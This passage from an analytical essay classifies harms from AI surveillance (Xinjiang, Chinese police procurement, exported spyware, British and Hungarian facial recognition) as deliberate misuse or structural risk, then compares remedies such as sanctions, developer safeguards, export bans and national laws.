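| Xinjiang | No. Replacing one official or supplier would have changed little, but the central leadership could have prevented most of it. | Yes. Leaders chose mass detention as the means, whatever danger they believed they faced. | Probably not. Linked databases and a huge workforce did most of the work. |
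| Chinese police procurement | Yes for one police chief or company, no for the central government. Beijing sets the promotion rules, and the state supplies the contracts. | Mostly yes. Police bought more facial recognition just after unrest, presumably to prevent more of it. | Probably somewhat. Facial recognition limited surges of unrest, while cameras without it did not. |
| Exported systems | Yes for most sellers, often no for the buying government. Customers found other suppliers, but a ruler's own order could be decisive. | Mixed. Museveni wanted an opponent's messages, while many other buyers wanted less crime. | Unclear. The best-documented abuses relied on spyware and filtering that need little or no AI. |
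| Democratic deployments | Mostly yes for one city or police force, no for a national parliament. Forces with similar budgets want similar tools, but a law can bind them all. | Mostly no, with exceptions. British police look mainly for wanted people, while Hungary's parliament targeted a banned march. | Yes for live scanning, less so elsewhere. Officers could not check hundreds of thousands of faces by eye. |

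The tests conflict most clearly in the cases of Xinjiang and British facial recognition. The harm in Xinjiang is the gravest and most clearly intended, but its link to machine learning is weak. Live scanning in Britain depends on machine learning, but the harm, a loss of anonymity, is much milder and mostly a side effect of looking for criminals.

Four groups of prominent cases can't establish a general rule, but there is a plausible reason for this pattern. A government that wants repression badly enough will commit the labour it requires, as Beijing did. Cheap software makes the most difference to governments with only a weak reason to watch people, because they would not have bothered when surveillance took more labour. If so, Xinjiang, the best-known example of AI surveillance, is a poor guide to what AI adds.

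The intent and single-actor tests conflict on Chinese police procurement for another reason. A police chief who buys facial recognition after a protest wants to prevent the next one, so the purchase is deliberate misuse under the intent test. The single-actor test depends on whether the chief's motives made a difference. They probably didn't, because a different chief under the same promotion rules would probably buy it too, so the harm is structural under that test even though the chief can be fully to blame.

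The result of the single-actor test also depends on which actor we examine. In all four cases, we find a structural cause when we look at a local official or a company, but it mostly disappears when we look at the national government. Anyone who calls a harm structural should therefore say which level of actor they mean.

### Does "structural" still exclude anything?

Some definitions of structural risk are broad enough to include nearly everything, not only deliberate repression. Kilian, for example, classes the use of AI to design a bioweapon as a structural risk with a prior cause in the AI system, because new capabilities made the attack easier. By that reasoning, almost any misuse of a new tool is structural.

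Shah and colleagues describe structural harm in two ways, which can classify the same case differently. The first description covers harms that would still have happened if one person had behaved differently, or if one system had had different alignment or safety controls. The second covers harms for which no single agent is at fault. In the earlier example of five companies ready to supply the same secret police, changing one company's behaviour would not prevent the harm, so it fits the first description. All five are at fault, so whether it fits the second depends on whether "no single agent" means that nobody is to blame or that the blame is shared.

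The first description is better for this subject because it leaves blame as a separate question. Under it, the decision to detain Uyghurs en masse is not structural at the level of China's leaders, because a different decision would have prevented most of the harm. The Hungarian parliament's decision to allow face scans at banned marches is not structural either. The spread of facial recognition among police forces with similar budgets is structural, and so is the ease with which repressive governments find another seller.

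A structural risk counts as a risk from AI only if it also passes the technology test, which requires that enough AI be involved. The promotion rules for Chinese county leaders were a structural cause of repression, but the first phase of the Golden Shield used too little AI to pass the test.

Clarke and Whittlestone accept that one could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but warn that this category would have unclear edges. In the invented example, a successor has an 81% chance of continuing the surveillance at $20 and a 10% chance at $90, and no particular percentage marks the point where misuse ends. Estimating the chance that a successor would continue would be more informative than arguing about the label.

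### Which remedies suit which label?

Classifying a harm as misuse favours measures against particular people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment to deter others. Such measures suit Xinjiang in principle, because a few leaders made the crucial decisions. In practice, foreign governments have little power over those leaders, and American sanctions did not even name Xi, so the measures may not work even where the misuse label is correct.

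AI companies have their own remedies for misuse. Shah and colleagues propose limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, monitoring what users do and protecting models from theft. These measures depend on the developer trying to stop the user, so they can't work when a company builds a system to order for a police force. A government might well pass the vetting for a general-purpose model, too. The military's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a developer objects.

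Treating the harm as structural favours rules that bind many actors at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think such rules need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance and the political means to punish violations. They are hopeful partly because structural risks are collective, so even competitors can gain by cooperating to reduce them. For example, two nuclear powers may both be safer if neither tracks the other's submarines.

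That hope doesn't extend to repression. A ruler who spies on opponents gains from it, and the people it harms have no part in the negotiations. Two autocrats have no obvious reason to agree to stop watching their own citizens, and they might prefer to exchange advice on surveillance. Treating domestic repression like an arms race would therefore produce treaties that the worst offenders have no reason to sign.

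Collective rules make more sense for sellers. If each exporting country fears that its companies will lose contracts to foreign rivals, a joint ban could let all of them refuse sales and lose less business. Such a ban would need the main suppliers, including China, to take part. Restrictions that leave out a major supplier may also speed up the search for substitutes. Kilian argues that American limits on advanced chips created a black market and accelerated China's own chip production.

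When a harm is both structural and deliberate, Shah and colleagues recommend combining the measures that suit each cause. For example, a country could prosecute officials who search police databases to track opponents, and limit what those databases contain. Sania and colleagues would start earlier, when officials are still justifying, buying and connecting a system. They advise developers to assume that governments may repurpose a system and to build technical safeguards into it, since users can bypass written procedures.

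Some countermeasures apply to both structural harm and deliberate misuse. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recommends that supporters of democracy demystify the software and challenge the belief that it sees everything. This could weaken a ruler's hold whether he planned the surveillance for years or bought it because it was cheap. It would have helped much less in Xinjiang, where people had good reason to believe that the police would come.

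Democracies have the best chance of addressing the structural part of the problem because their parliaments can change the incentives of every police force at once. If one city refuses to buy cameras, its neighbours can keep using theirs, but a national law can limit all cameras, including those the police already own. Politicians have a reason not to pass such a law, however, because voters will blame them for the next attack.
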